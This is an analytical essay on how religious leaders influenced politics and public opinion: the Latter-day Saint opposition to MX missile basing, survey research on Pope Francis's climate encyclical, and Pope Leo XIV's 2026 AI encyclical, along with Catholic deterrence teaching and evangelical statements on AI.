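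The leadership of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is the First Presidency, which consists of the church's president and his counsellors. On May 5, 1981, they published the *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981). They began by deploring the arms race and the building of "vast arsenals of nuclear weaponry". Most of the statement, however, was about the effects of the project on the region:

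- So many targets in one place would put an unfair share of the danger on the people living there, and might even invite an attack.
- Construction would use scarce water and damage a fragile environment.
- Tens of thousands of temporary workers would cause serious social problems.

The leaders also noted that the plan relied on a treaty the United States had never ratified. Without limits on Soviet warheads, the Soviets could build enough to hit every shelter, and the Americans would have to keep adding shelters.

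They ended with a religious argument. Their ancestors had come to the West to carry the "gospel of peace" to the world, and they thought that building a weapon there that could destroy much of civilisation would deny that gospel. They asked the government to find another way to protect the country, sooner and with fewer hazards, but did not call for the United States to cancel the missile or to disarm.

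The New York Times accused the church of "an oddly selective summons to national morality" on behalf of a local interest, according to Today in Mormon History's *40 years ago today* (2021). The charge has some force because the church's leaders spoke up when the missiles were coming to Utah, though they said they would have objected to such a concentration anywhere. Their president, Spencer Kimball, had also criticised militarism earlier, complaining that "we are a warlike people" (quoted in Hillam and Andrews, *Mormons and Foreign Policy*, 1985). The leaders' moral concern was probably sincere, but it took a local threat to make them oppose a particular project.

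### How Utah and the Republicans reacted

The best account of Utah opinion is *The Orchid and the Missile*, a memoir by a Latter-day Saint ecologist who worked on the MX project for Utah's governor. He recalls that Utahns overwhelmingly supported the missile before the church's May 1981 statement, out of patriotism and hope for jobs. He writes that the statement "slowly began to turn the tide" and that church members moved from strong support to a more equivocal position. He was finishing his doctorate in Massachusetts when the statement came out, so he saw only part of this himself.

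Support may have been weaker than he remembers, at least in neighbouring Nevada. EBSCO cites a poll from February 1980, more than a year before the statement, in which 39% of Nevadans opposed the deployment, 37% favoured it and 24% were unsure. Without comparable Utah polls from before and after the statement, nobody can say how many people the church persuaded.

Utah's two senators, Orrin Hatch and Jake Garn, were both Republicans and Latter-day Saints. According to the blog Today in Mormon History, they had ardently supported the MX missile project and immediately reversed their positions. "Immediately" may oversimplify the change, since Garn had already submitted questions to witnesses at a hearing in May 1980 (U.S. Senate, *MX Missile Basing Mode*, 1980). But if the blog is roughly right, this is the clearest case in the nuclear debate of Republican politicians moving towards their church's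 position. Henry Hyde, who agreed with the Catholic bishops on abortion, had not moved towards their position on the nuclear freeze.

On October 2, 1981, Reagan announced that the MX would go into existing silos instead. A local newspaper in the Utah Digital Newspapers archive reported that this surprised almost everyone, so people in Utah evidently didn't think the church's opposition had settled the matter.

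Reagan gave his reasons a year later in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982). He still considered the idea of hiding missiles "fundamentally sound", but the cost had reached $40 billion to $50 billion. He also thought the burden on westerners in "water, land, social disruption, and environmental damage" was unreasonable.

The second reason reads like a summary of the First Presidency's statement, but ranchers and environmentalists had made the same complaints. The ecologist found that the planned roads would run through ranchers' homes, and that the official environmental study recorded spring plants in February, when a nearby weather station had a metre of snow. He concluded that somebody had made up the data. Groups campaigning for disarmament and lower taxes had attacked the plan before Reagan took office. Utah's Democratic governor and Nevada's Republican governor also opposed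 it.

Reagan's friend Paul Laxalt, a Republican senator from Nevada who had chaired his presidential campaign, also opposed the shelters. Military doubts added to the pressure, because the plan worked only if the United States could build shelters faster than the Soviets built warheads. Because Reagan had inherited the plan from Carter, he could drop it without admitting a mistake of his own.

The church probably helped tip a decision that was already in doubt. It made the project much harder to defend in Utah, where most people were Latter-day Saints. Church leaders helped stop a plan for where to put the missile, but the United States still built and deployed it. The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) therefore overstates their influence when it writes that they "helped stop a weapons program in its tracks".

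### Why nobody called the church partisan

A Democratic president had proposed the shelter plan, Republicans had taken it up, and it had support from both parties in Congress. The statement also came ten months before Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution. Latter-day Saints who heard the statement therefore had no strong cue from party leaders about which side to take.

The church's reputation also helped. In 1976 its leaders opposed the Equal Rights Amendment and urged members to work to defeat it, according to FAIR's *Mormonism and politics/Church involvement*. Republicans who had welcomed that intervention could hardly dismiss the same leaders as liberals five years later. MX supporters did criticise them, but mainly for putting Utah first, which is not a partisan charge.

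The church also asked very little of Republicans. Hatch and Garn could oppose the shelters, please most of their voters and still support the missile, higher defence spending and Reagan. A Catholic Republican who accepted the bishops' whole position in 1983 would have had to oppose Reagan's policies on first use, new weapons and nuclear testing. Because Reagan dropped the shelter plan within five months, Latter-day Saints never faced a long conflict between their president and their church.

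Finally, the church's members were concentrated where the decision had to be carried out. Latter-day Saints were a majority in Utah, and the Air Force needed Utah's land and water. Catholics were far more numerous, but they were spread across the country and were a minority in most states, so few senators had to worry about opposing them on a single issue.

A national campaign to limit a technology could copy some of this by recruiting a conservative church early, before the parties take sides. It would be much harder to reproduce a small request from a church whose members dominate the one state where the government wants to build. If the First Presidency had asked Reagan to cancel the MX altogether, Utah's Republican senators would have had to choose between their church and their president's defence policy, and they might have sided with the president.

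## What happened when a pope spoke on climate change, an issue already divided by party?

On June 18, 2015, Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment. He accepted the scientific consensus that human activity is warming the planet and warned that the poor would suffer most. He asked governments to cut emissions drastically within a few years and people in rich countries to change how they live.

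By then Americans had been dividing by party over climate change for more than a decade. Shortly before the release, the Pew Research Center found that 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans thought people were warming the planet.

Catholic Republican politicians quickly signaled to other Republicans how to respond, some of them before the encyclical was published. Jeb Bush, who was running for president, said he didn't get his economic policy from the pope. Rick Santorum, a former senator, said the Church should leave science to scientists. Both men denied that Francis's authority extended to climate change, without challenging it on religious matters, much as Kahan's participants had doubted the expertise of scientists they disagreed with.

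The news spread slowly, and in mid-July fewer than one in three Americans and 40% of Catholics knew that Francis was trying to make global warming a priority for the Church, according to *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change* (2015). Several research teams had questioned people before the release and could question them again afterwards, so the evidence about this encyclical is much better than the evidence about the bishops' 1983 letter.

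### Did concern rise?

Edward Maibach of George Mason University and his colleagues surveyed the same Americans in the spring of 2015 and again in early October, soon after Francis visited the United States and addressed Congress. The share who thought global warming was happening rose from 64% to 74% among Catholics and from 62% to 66% among all Americans, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. The team's report, *The Francis Effect* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2015), concluded that the pope's teaching had contributed to greater public engagement with the issue.

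The panel had 905 members, according to Commonweal. Because the same people answered both times, the rise can't have come from interviewing different Catholics, as it might have in the 1984 figures on military spending. But everyone in the panel lived through the same six months, so other events in that period could have contributed to the rise. Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015) noted that scientists, activists, politicians and other religious leaders were also warning about climate change that year, though in its view Francis's voice had carried furthest.

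If about a fifth of the panel was Catholic, belief in global warming must have risen by only 2 or 3 points among everyone else. Most of the 10-point rise among Catholics therefore needs an explanation specific to Catholics, and the pope is the obvious candidate. But a fifth of the panel is only about 180 people, so the 10-point figure is imprecise.

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2015) reports a separate survey of 1,330 adults that autumn, in which 46% of Catholics saw global warming as a moral issue, up from 36% in March. Among non-Catholics the share rose from 35% to 40%. The rise was 5 points larger among Catholics, but with only about 300 Catholics in each survey, that difference has a margin of error of about 9 points and could easily be chance. The share who saw global warming as a matter of social justice rose by 10 points among Catholics and 2 among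 others, a difference about as large as its margin of error.

In the same survey, a third of Catholics and 13% of non-Catholics said the pope's position had affected their own views at least a little. Yet only 4% of all respondents said they had changed their opinion about global warming in the past year. These results can be consistent, since a Catholic who already believed in global warming could have become more worried about it without feeling she had changed her mind.

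People are also poor judges of what persuaded them, and a Catholic who admires Francis may credit him for a view she already held. The National Surveys on Energy and Environment, which Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* describes as a project of the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College, asked a similar question. About 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced that the planet was warming and that people needed to act, while 3% said it had made them less convinced. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Catholics gave nearly identical answers. In the survey by Leiserowitz and Maibach, Catholics were far more likely than others to say Francis had influenced them, so even the self-reports conflict on whether he had more effect on Catholics than on others.

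Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* that support for national climate policies changed little, but they were more interested in whether people acted on their beliefs. Among people who were already very concerned, those who had heard more from the pope became more willing to join a climate campaign and more likely to reward companies for good behaviour. There was no significant increase in contacting government officials, and the pope's message had no effect on people who were less concerned to begin with. This effect is useful to a campaign that needs volunteers, but it does nothing to narrow a partisan gap because most of the people energised are already on one side.

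### Did the encyclical backfire?

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, led by Nan Li, came to a gloomier conclusion in 2016. They interviewed 1,381 people by telephone in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 two weeks after it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change*. They included extra Catholics so they could study them separately, and compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who hadn't.

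Liberals who had heard of Pope Francis's encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also rated Francis as less credible on climate change than those who didn't. Li and her colleagues concluded that the pope's appeal backfired among conservatives, whose political identity overrode their deference to religious authority.

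This comparison can mislead because people who hear about an encyclical differ from people who don't. They follow the news more closely, and Zaller's work suggests that such people already hold the most partisan opinions. Suppose that 20% of conservatives who follow politics closely worry about the climate, compared with 40% of other conservatives. If only the first group hears about the encyclical, the share who worry will be 20 points lower among conservatives who know about it than among the rest, even though nobody has changed their mind. Among liberals, those who know about it will be more worried than the rest for the same reason, and the overall result will look like a backfire.

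Li's team also counted as aware some people who had answered before the encyclical came out. About 16% of those interviewed in the week before the release had heard that Francis was planning one. They can't have been reacting to the document itself, though early news reports may have influenced them.

To check for this problem, the researchers looked at 602 people who had answered both before and after the release. Of these, 175 had first heard of the encyclical between the two interviews, and 270 still hadn't heard of it. The 175 kept largely the same views on climate change and did not become significantly more divided. The group is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that much of the division that looked like a backfire predated the encyclical.

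Asheley Landrum and others on the Pennsylvania team analysed the same 602 people more fully in a paper summarised in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017). Knowing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they thought it would hurt the poor most. It did raise Francis's credibility on the subject, mainly among liberals, while conservatives were less likely to think more highly of him.

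Landrum and her colleagues interpreted this as identity-protective reasoning. They also reported an indirect effect on beliefs, because people who found Francis more credible were more concerned about the climate. That part of the argument is weaker because the causation could run the other way. A person who became more worried about the climate during a hot summer might then find the pope more convincing.

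### Telling persuasion from self-selection

The surest way to deal with self-selection is to assign the message at random. Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2017) did this with a national sample of 1,212 adults, showing some of them a photograph of Francis before asking about climate change. They explained in an erratum to *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* that the photograph came with a sentence about the encyclical and its call for people of all faiths to address climate change together, followed by a question about how much participants had heard of it.

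This brief reminder made people, particularly Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. It also made Democrats feel more personally responsible for causing climate change and for doing something about it. In the same survey, 29% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans already knew at least a moderate amount about the pope's position, which shows why self-selection matters in the other studies.

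But the experiment doesn't show that the encyclical persuaded anyone in ordinary life. The researchers measured the effect within a single survey. It was stronger among people who already knew about the pope's views, so the researchers thought the photograph had mostly reminded people of something they had already heard. The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of Francis from the effect of his message, because participants saw both together. Two of the four researchers worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns on climate change, though random assignment limits how much their sympathies could have affected the result.

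The finding about Republicans is also narrow. Someone can agree that climate change is a moral issue and still doubt that people are causing it or oppose every policy for dealing with it.

In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) reanalyzed the before-and-after data from Maibach's team by comparing Catholics who went to church at least once a week with everyone else. This avoids asking people whether they had heard of the encyclical, and few Catholics would start going to Mass every week because of a papal letter on the climate.

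Support for action on climate change rose more among the weekly churchgoers than among other people. The churchgoers also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, and those who had doubted that it was happening became more certain that it was, though neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The result for doubters probably rests on very few people, about 15 if a fifth of the 905 panel members were Catholic, a third of those Catholics went to church weekly and a quarter of those churchgoers were doubters. Across all Catholics, the encyclical had little effect on belief in global warming.

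Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that people who became more certain that the planet was warming tended to want more action, whereas coming to see it as a religious issue made little difference. If they are right, Bush and Santorum chose an effective criticism when they questioned the pope's competence on science and economics. It would also mean that a church's moral arguments, where it has the most authority, may win less support for a policy than its claims about the facts.

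The table sets out what each kind of comparison can establish.

| Comparison | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after | Whether opinion changed | Anything else that happened in those months |
| People who had and hadn't heard, at one time | Whether the two groups differ | People with stronger views were more likely to hear |
| Changes among people who newly heard and people who still hadn't | Whether hearing went with a change of view | Other news that reached the first group |
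| Changes among weekly churchgoers and everyone else | Whether regular churchgoers changed more | Other events that affected churchgoers in particular |
| People who did and didn't see the pope, chosen at random | Whether a reminder of his message changes answers | Very little, but the effect may not last |

Most of the results are compatible once these differences are clear. Reminding people of Francis could make them think about climate change in moral terms, at least for a few minutes. Catholics as a group became somewhat more concerned by October, and concern probably rose most among regular churchgoers. The claim that he pushed conservatives further from climate action has the weakest support, because it depends mainly on the comparison most exposed to self-selection.

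Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. The Pennsylvania team finished its interviews on July 2, while conservative commentators were still attacking the encyclical. Maibach's team surveyed its panel again just after a papal visit that had filled the news for days. Li and her colleagues suggested that opinion might have shifted once the coverage became less contentious. It is also possible that the October figures reflect a brief surge of goodwill that faded.

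### What the bishops passed on

Catholics were more likely to hear about the encyclical in the media than in church. Religion News Service reported that 56% of Catholics in Maibach's panel had come across the pope's views on global warming in the media, while only 18% had heard them discussed in church at least a little. American priests had been just as quiet about the bishops' letter on nuclear weapons.

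This time the American bishops also said little about climate change. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke examined 12,077 columns that bishops wrote for their official diocesan publications between June 2014 and June 2019, covering 171 of the country's 178 dioceses. Of the 201 bishops, 74% never mentioned climate change, according to Newswise's *U.S. Bishops Silent on Moral Issue of Climate Change, New Study Finds*, and only 29 columns described it as urgent. In 69% of the dioceses, none of the bishops' columns mentioned it during those five years.

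Religion News Service's *Study* (2021) reports that only 93 columns mentioned climate change, and that nine of those named a particular policy, such as the Paris Agreement. Francis had mentioned climate change 24 times in the encyclical and abortion once, but when the bishops wrote about the encyclical, they mentioned the two equally often.

Danielsen and her colleagues said their findings don't prove that the bishops kept quiet because they were conservative. A bishop may have seen climate policy as a matter of prudential judgment, or thought his readers cared more about other things. Bishops also communicate in ways other than columns, and their national conference had called for action on climate change as early as 2001. But a diocesan column takes little effort to write, so a bishop who never mentioned climate change in his columns in five years was probably not urging his priests to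 preach about it.

The silence makes it harder to say what the encyclical reveals about religious authority. Catholic Republicans who heard about it on television or talk radio often heard criticism of it at the same time. Rush Limbaugh, the most popular conservative radio host, likened the pope's views to Marxism. Far fewer heard about it in their own parish, from a priest they knew. The studies therefore measure what a pope can do largely by himself, and can't show what would have happened if most of his bishops had backed him.

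Few Catholics heard about the encyclical in church, which makes it harder to explain why weekly churchgoers seem to have changed most in Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's study. They may have trusted Francis more or paid closer attention when he was in the news. The group was small, so part of the difference may also have been chance.

### Did conservative Catholics change their view of the climate or of the pope?

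The conservative Catholics whose views changed after the encyclical seem mostly to have changed their opinion of the pope. In the Pennsylvania surveys, people who heard of the encyclical hardly changed their opinions about the climate, but their opinion of Francis as a guide to the subject shifted according to their politics. Kahan's account of identity-protective reasoning would predict this.

Religious loyalty still had some influence. When the researchers followed the same people over time, conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower their rating of Francis's credibility. Leiserowitz and Maibach found that the share of the public that trusted him as a source of information about global warming rose between March and October, from 67% to 77% among Catholics and from 47% to 56% among non-Catholics.

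None of these studies shows that the partisan gap on climate change narrowed. When Francis issued another letter on the climate in 2023, Inside Climate News' *Religious Leaders May Be Key to Breaking Climate Action Gridlock, Poll Suggests* reported that Americans with stronger religious convictions were still often more doubtful about climate science. The National Catholic Reporter reported that by 2024, 35% of Republican-leaning Catholics had an unfavourable view of Francis, the highest share Pew had recorded, though they also objected to his criticism of capitalism and his approach to gay and divorced Catholics.

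## What have the Vatican and Pope Leo XIV said about AI?

The Vatican started its work on AI with a voluntary code, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics, signed it on February 28, 2020, with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. They promised to respect six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. These principles don't limit how fast a company can build AI. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024.

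In his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024, Pope Francis urged governments to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. That June, he asked G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and told them that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

In January 2025, before Leo XIV became pope, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. They argued that AI is a product of human intelligence and not another form of it, because it performs tasks without understanding, a body or relationships. Some AI researchers fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival, and the departments wrote that this danger deserved serious attention.

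Leo XIV was elected on May 8, 2025, and explained his choice of name to the cardinals two days later. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on workers' rights and the duties of employers and the state. Leo XIV thought AI was another industrial revolution and needed a similar response. The comparison suggests that he wanted restraints on AI but not a halt to its development, since Leo XIII called for fair wages and workers' associations but did not call for an end to factory building.

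### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He presented it himself ten days later in the Vatican's New Synod Hall, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Popes usually leave such presentations to others. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the speakers.

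In paragraph 104, Leo wrote that AI is not morally neutral, whereas many people think a tool is only as good or bad as the person using it. If Leo is right, governments have reason to examine how companies design and train AI systems before anyone uses them, as well as to punish harmful uses.

Two paragraphs later, he defended people who call for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI", and described this as a form of responsible care.

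Paragraph 107 is about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the values and intentions people want them to have. Researchers mostly treat this as a technical problem. Leo raised the political problem of who chooses those values, which would remain even if the researchers succeeded. Making AI more moral won't solve this, he wrote, "if that morality is determined by a few". He wanted robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who accept their responsibility.

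Olah partly agreed, saying at the launch that AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). But Leo was asking for outsiders with legal powers, and an outside critic who only tells companies when they are failing leaves the decisions with them.

The most quoted idea in the encyclical is that AI must be "disarmed" (paragraph 110). Leo said at the launch that he reached this view after talking to people in the industry, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human control, according to the St. Louis Review. By "disarmed" he meant freed from the thinking that makes AI "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", which covers commercial and political power as well as weapons. He added that disarming wasn't enough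 and that "we must build", so he didn't expect AI to be eliminated, as missiles are when a missile force is disarmed, and he wanted more people to have a say in it.

Leo was strictest about killing, ruling in paragraphs 197 to 200 that people may not leave lethal decisions to machines. *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, an Associated Press report (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026), quoted his phrase "not permissible" and noted that he also wanted the chain of command behind every AI-assisted strike to be known. An army might try to comply by having an officer approve each target that an AI system proposes. If the officer has a few seconds per target, he probably isn't deciding anything, but under Leo's second demand he or his superiors would at least have to answer for the result.

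### Does Leo ask for a pause?

Pope Leo XIV calls for an outright prohibition only on letting AI make lethal decisions. He wants everything else regulated, and he wants governments to be able to slow the technology down. He doesn't ask for a pause in AI development or for a general ban.

Several headlines on the day of publication went further:

- NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026) replaced one important word. Leo had written about a slower pace in *adopting* AI. A hospital that waits a year before using a diagnostic program is adopting AI slowly, while the company that made the program may already be training its successor.
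- Statement's *Pope Calls on Governments to Slow AI Development* (2026) relied on paragraph 107, where Leo asked for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". This sentence isn't limited to adoption, so the headline is closer to the text. But Leo was asking for governments to have the ability to slow things down, and he didn't say when they should use it or on which systems.
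- Gujarat Samachar's *Pope Leo calls for global AI slowdown, warns of endless conflict* (2026) made it sound as if he had proposed a worldwide agreement to slow down. He was addressing the whole world, but the two passages on speed contain no such plan.

The headlines had some basis. Someone who wants politicians to be able to slow things down "when everything is accelerating" presumably thinks that things are accelerating now and that at least some slowing would be good. Winfield and her colleagues, who plainly knew the text, also wrote that Leo had appealed several times to developers and political leaders to "just slow down" and reflect. It is fair to say that he favours a slower pace, but saying he has called for a global slowdown goes too far, because readers will take that as a policy.

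Leo's two paragraphs are much less specific than an actual pause proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A campaigner can ask a senator to support that request. A senator who agrees with Leo's paragraphs could still vote for or against a pause, since even someone who thinks a pause would be reckless can agree that a slower pace is responsible "at times".

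The difference between slowing down and pausing was easy to miss by September, when people were arguing about an actual pause. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, an analysis for the Jesuit magazine *America*, wrote that Leo had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium". "Pause" is too strong a description of the encyclical, but Leo had defended slowing down months before it became a headline issue, so nobody could reasonably accuse him of joining a fashionable cause.

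### His statements since the encyclical

Leo kept discussing AI with different audiences, including legislators, who would have to write the laws he had asked for in May. On August 21, 2026, he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose members had chosen human dignity and AI as the theme of their annual meeting. He called that theme "one of the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*).

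On September 28, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked Pope Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. By then, several AI companies had called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up, and President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax" (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*).

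Leo said that the experts' concerns should be taken seriously and were not "fake news" spread for financial or other gain. The reporter had practically invited him to propose something for the two governments to do, but he proposed talks between political leaders, AI companies and social organisations about what was already happening and what might come. He also said that he wasn't in panic mode and slept at night.

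Leo was more explicit than before about his fears in The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), which quotes him as wanting to keep AI from reaching "a point where it could destroy humanity". Campaigners for a pause share that aim, but Leo wanted to pursue it through dialogue, study and investigation, and he was "relatively optimistic" that these would work. The Vatican had also set up a commission on AI, at first to coordinate how Vatican City used the technology. People from many fields had been in touch since the encyclical came out.

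These remarks rest on a factual judgment that the experts might be right. Francis relied on scientists in the same way when he wrote about the climate, and his Republican critics replied that science was outside his competence. Leo's critics could make the same objection. He studied mathematics, and on the plane he mentioned a report from that afternoon about new guardrails from the chipmaker Nvidia, but that will not impress most of his critics.

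On October 30, Pope Leo addressed a group of AI scientists. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. He repeated that decisions about life and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and this time included decisions about freedom. He also thought many of the ethical principles were already known, but that the world lacked institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

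That last point is his most practical contribution to the debate about restraint. Principles like those in the Rome Call can't slow AI development if nobody can enforce them, and a government that restrains its own companies may worry that companies elsewhere will carry on. An international institution could address both problems. It could also enforce a pause if governments agreed on one, though Leo didn't ask for that.

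### How Catholic teaching on deterrence changed

*Magnifica Humanitas* is also about war, and it is much more critical of nuclear weapons than the American bishops were in 1983, when they accepted deterrence on strict conditions as a step towards disarmament. The Church gradually moved away from that position over the following decades.

After the Cold War, Vatican officials began to argue that governments had stopped meeting the conditions. Archbishop Celestino Migliore, the Holy See's representative at the United Nations, told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2005 that the Church had never accepted deterrence as a permanent measure. He said deterrence was now driving the development of new weapons and so preventing disarmament. A few months later Benedict XVI called the belief that nuclear arms make a country secure "completely fallacious".

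Neither man had said that merely having the weapons was wrong. Francis first said this on November 10, 2017, at a Vatican conference on disarmament. He cited the catastrophic effects of any use and the risk of an accidental detonation, and condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". Two months earlier, the Holy See had ratified the new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. In Hiroshima in 2019, Francis said plainly that possessing nuclear weapons was immoral.

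In 1982 the bishops' committee warned that the Church might one day have to condemn the possession of nuclear weapons, and Pope Francis did so in 2017.

Francis's argument about accidents also differs in kind from the bishops'. The bishops mostly asked what a government intended to do with its weapons, and a government can change its intentions. Francis's objection applies whatever a government intends, because no government can remove the risk of an accident while it keeps the weapons.

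His condemnation still left a dilemma for a Catholic defence minister who believed that possessing nuclear weapons was wrong but that her country would be attacked without them. Leo addressed the second belief in paragraph 194, where he called it erroneous to think that deterrence is necessary. If deterrence isn't needed to prevent nuclear war or to protect the independence of nations, the American bishops no longer have their reason for tolerating it.

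But whether it is needed is partly a hard question of fact. Defenders of deterrence point out that the nuclear powers have avoided a third world war since 1945. Critics reply that this may have been luck, and nobody can test what would have happened without the weapons. The bishops of 1983 would have treated such a claim as a judgment on which Catholics could disagree after serious thought. An encyclical has more authority than a letter from a national conference, but that authority doesn't make a claim about what deters governments a moral principle.

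Leo also called the just-war theory outdated, given what weapons can now do (paragraph 192). This was another step in the direction Francis took in 2020, when he wrote that it was very difficult to apply the old criteria any longer. The American bishops had built their whole case on those criteria. Leo's own rule that a human being must decide whether to kill is a little awkward without them, because it implies that some killing may be permissible, and the just-war criteria were the Church's traditional way of working out which.

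### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the 1983 letter

The table compares the two documents on four points that affect how easily a party could claim or reject them.

| | *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) | *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Principle or policy | Principles, plus positions on first use, testing and new weapons | Mostly principles, with a firm rule on lethal decisions |
| Audience | American Catholics and the American public debate | Catholics everywhere and all people of good will |
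| Drafting | Drafts debated in public, named witnesses, a recorded vote | Private consultation, contributors not named |
| Other subjects | Abortion, briefly | Work, migration, slavery, just war, deterrence |

The bishops called for an immediate halt to new nuclear weapons while Congress was debating a freeze, and people connected the two despite the bishops' disclaimer. Leo's wording in May 2026 was more general, so people were less likely to connect it to specific legislation. A politician of either party could quote him on human dignity and the dangers of concentrated power without committing to a bill.

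By September, named companies wanted a slowdown, the president's remarks seemed to dismiss the idea, and Winfield was summarising the encyclical as a call for "a slowdown of the technology". Leo hadn't changed his position, but his sentence about slowing things down had become easier to read as taking a side. Because he had spoken in general terms, he depended more on other people's summaries than the bishops did, who could point to exactly what they had and hadn't endorsed.

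The lack of detail also lets Catholics avoid a hard choice. In 1983, a Catholic official who supported NATO's strategy knew that he disagreed with his bishops about the first use of nuclear weapons. A Catholic who runs an AI company can read *Magnifica Humanitas*, agree that slowing down is sometimes right, and conclude that now isn't one of those times. He would find it much harder to reconcile the text with selling an army a weapon that chooses its own human targets.

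Leo wrote for a wider audience than the American bishops, who were citizens criticising their own government during a national debate. He was addressing 1.4 billion Catholics and anyone else who would listen. He condemned "opposing imperialisms" without naming a country, and at the launch the theologian Léocadie Lushombo warned that AI could further violate the rights of people in the Global South, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. These concerns don't fit neatly within either American party.

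Anna Rowlands, a British theologian who helped present the encyclical, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) she worried that Americans would reduce it to "some kind of drama between Trump and Leo". She accepted that the section on power raised questions for the United States, but said it also did so for other leaders and the technology industry. She was right about the text, but American readers had good reasons to think Leo was talking about them, because he is the first pope born in the United States and most of the leading AI companies are American.

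A universal letter also needs local people to apply it. The bishops' conference could write about the MX missile because its members knew what Congress was voting on. Leo left the local application to others. After Francis's climate encyclical, most American bishops didn't take up that work, at least in their diocesan columns.

Because the bishops drafted in public, critics could count how many of the bishops' experts were Democrats and present each revision as a win for one side. But the bishops could also show they had listened to Reagan's secretary of defense.

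Leo said that his encyclical "was born from listening" to scientists, engineers, policymakers, educators and parents. Winfield and colleagues report that Vatican officials had been talking to Silicon Valley companies for a decade, but declined to say who had contributed to the text. The Vatican published no drafts, so the White House had much less to lobby against. But sceptical readers have no list of contributors to check. The only AI company visible to them was Anthropic, because its co-founder was on the stage, and they might easily overestimate its influence.

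The bishops connected nuclear weapons to abortion, which gave Republicans something to like in a letter that was otherwise uncomfortable for them. Leo covered a much wider range of subjects. He defended migrants (paragraph 81), wrote that higher profits can't justify systematically sacrificing jobs, and became the first pope to apologise for the Holy See's part in legitimising slavery.

All of this follows from Leo's starting point, the dignity of every person, which has to include migrants and workers. It also gives American conservatives several reasons to stop reading the encyclical before they reach the paragraphs on AI. Migration is the most obvious, because the parties disagree about it so sharply. But presidents of both parties have kept the nuclear arsenal, so a Democrat who supports it has as much to object to in the passage on deterrence as a Republican does.

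## What have evangelicals and other American religious bodies said about AI?

American evangelicals published a statement on AI in April 2019, ten months before the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call. Since then, they and other American religious leaders have regularly issued resolutions, statements and open letters. The early ones were mostly guidance for Christians on how to think about AI and use it. From 2025 religious leaders wrote more often to politicians, and a few of them asked for a ban on building the most powerful systems, which Pope Leo hasn't done.

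### Southern Baptists on using AI

The Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on April 11, 2019. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), including J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention. In 12 articles, the signers stated what they affirmed and denied about medicine, work, sex, privacy and war. They rejected shifting moral responsibility from people to machines and condemned "manipulative and coercive" data collection. They also denied that AI is morally neutral, as Leo did seven years later.

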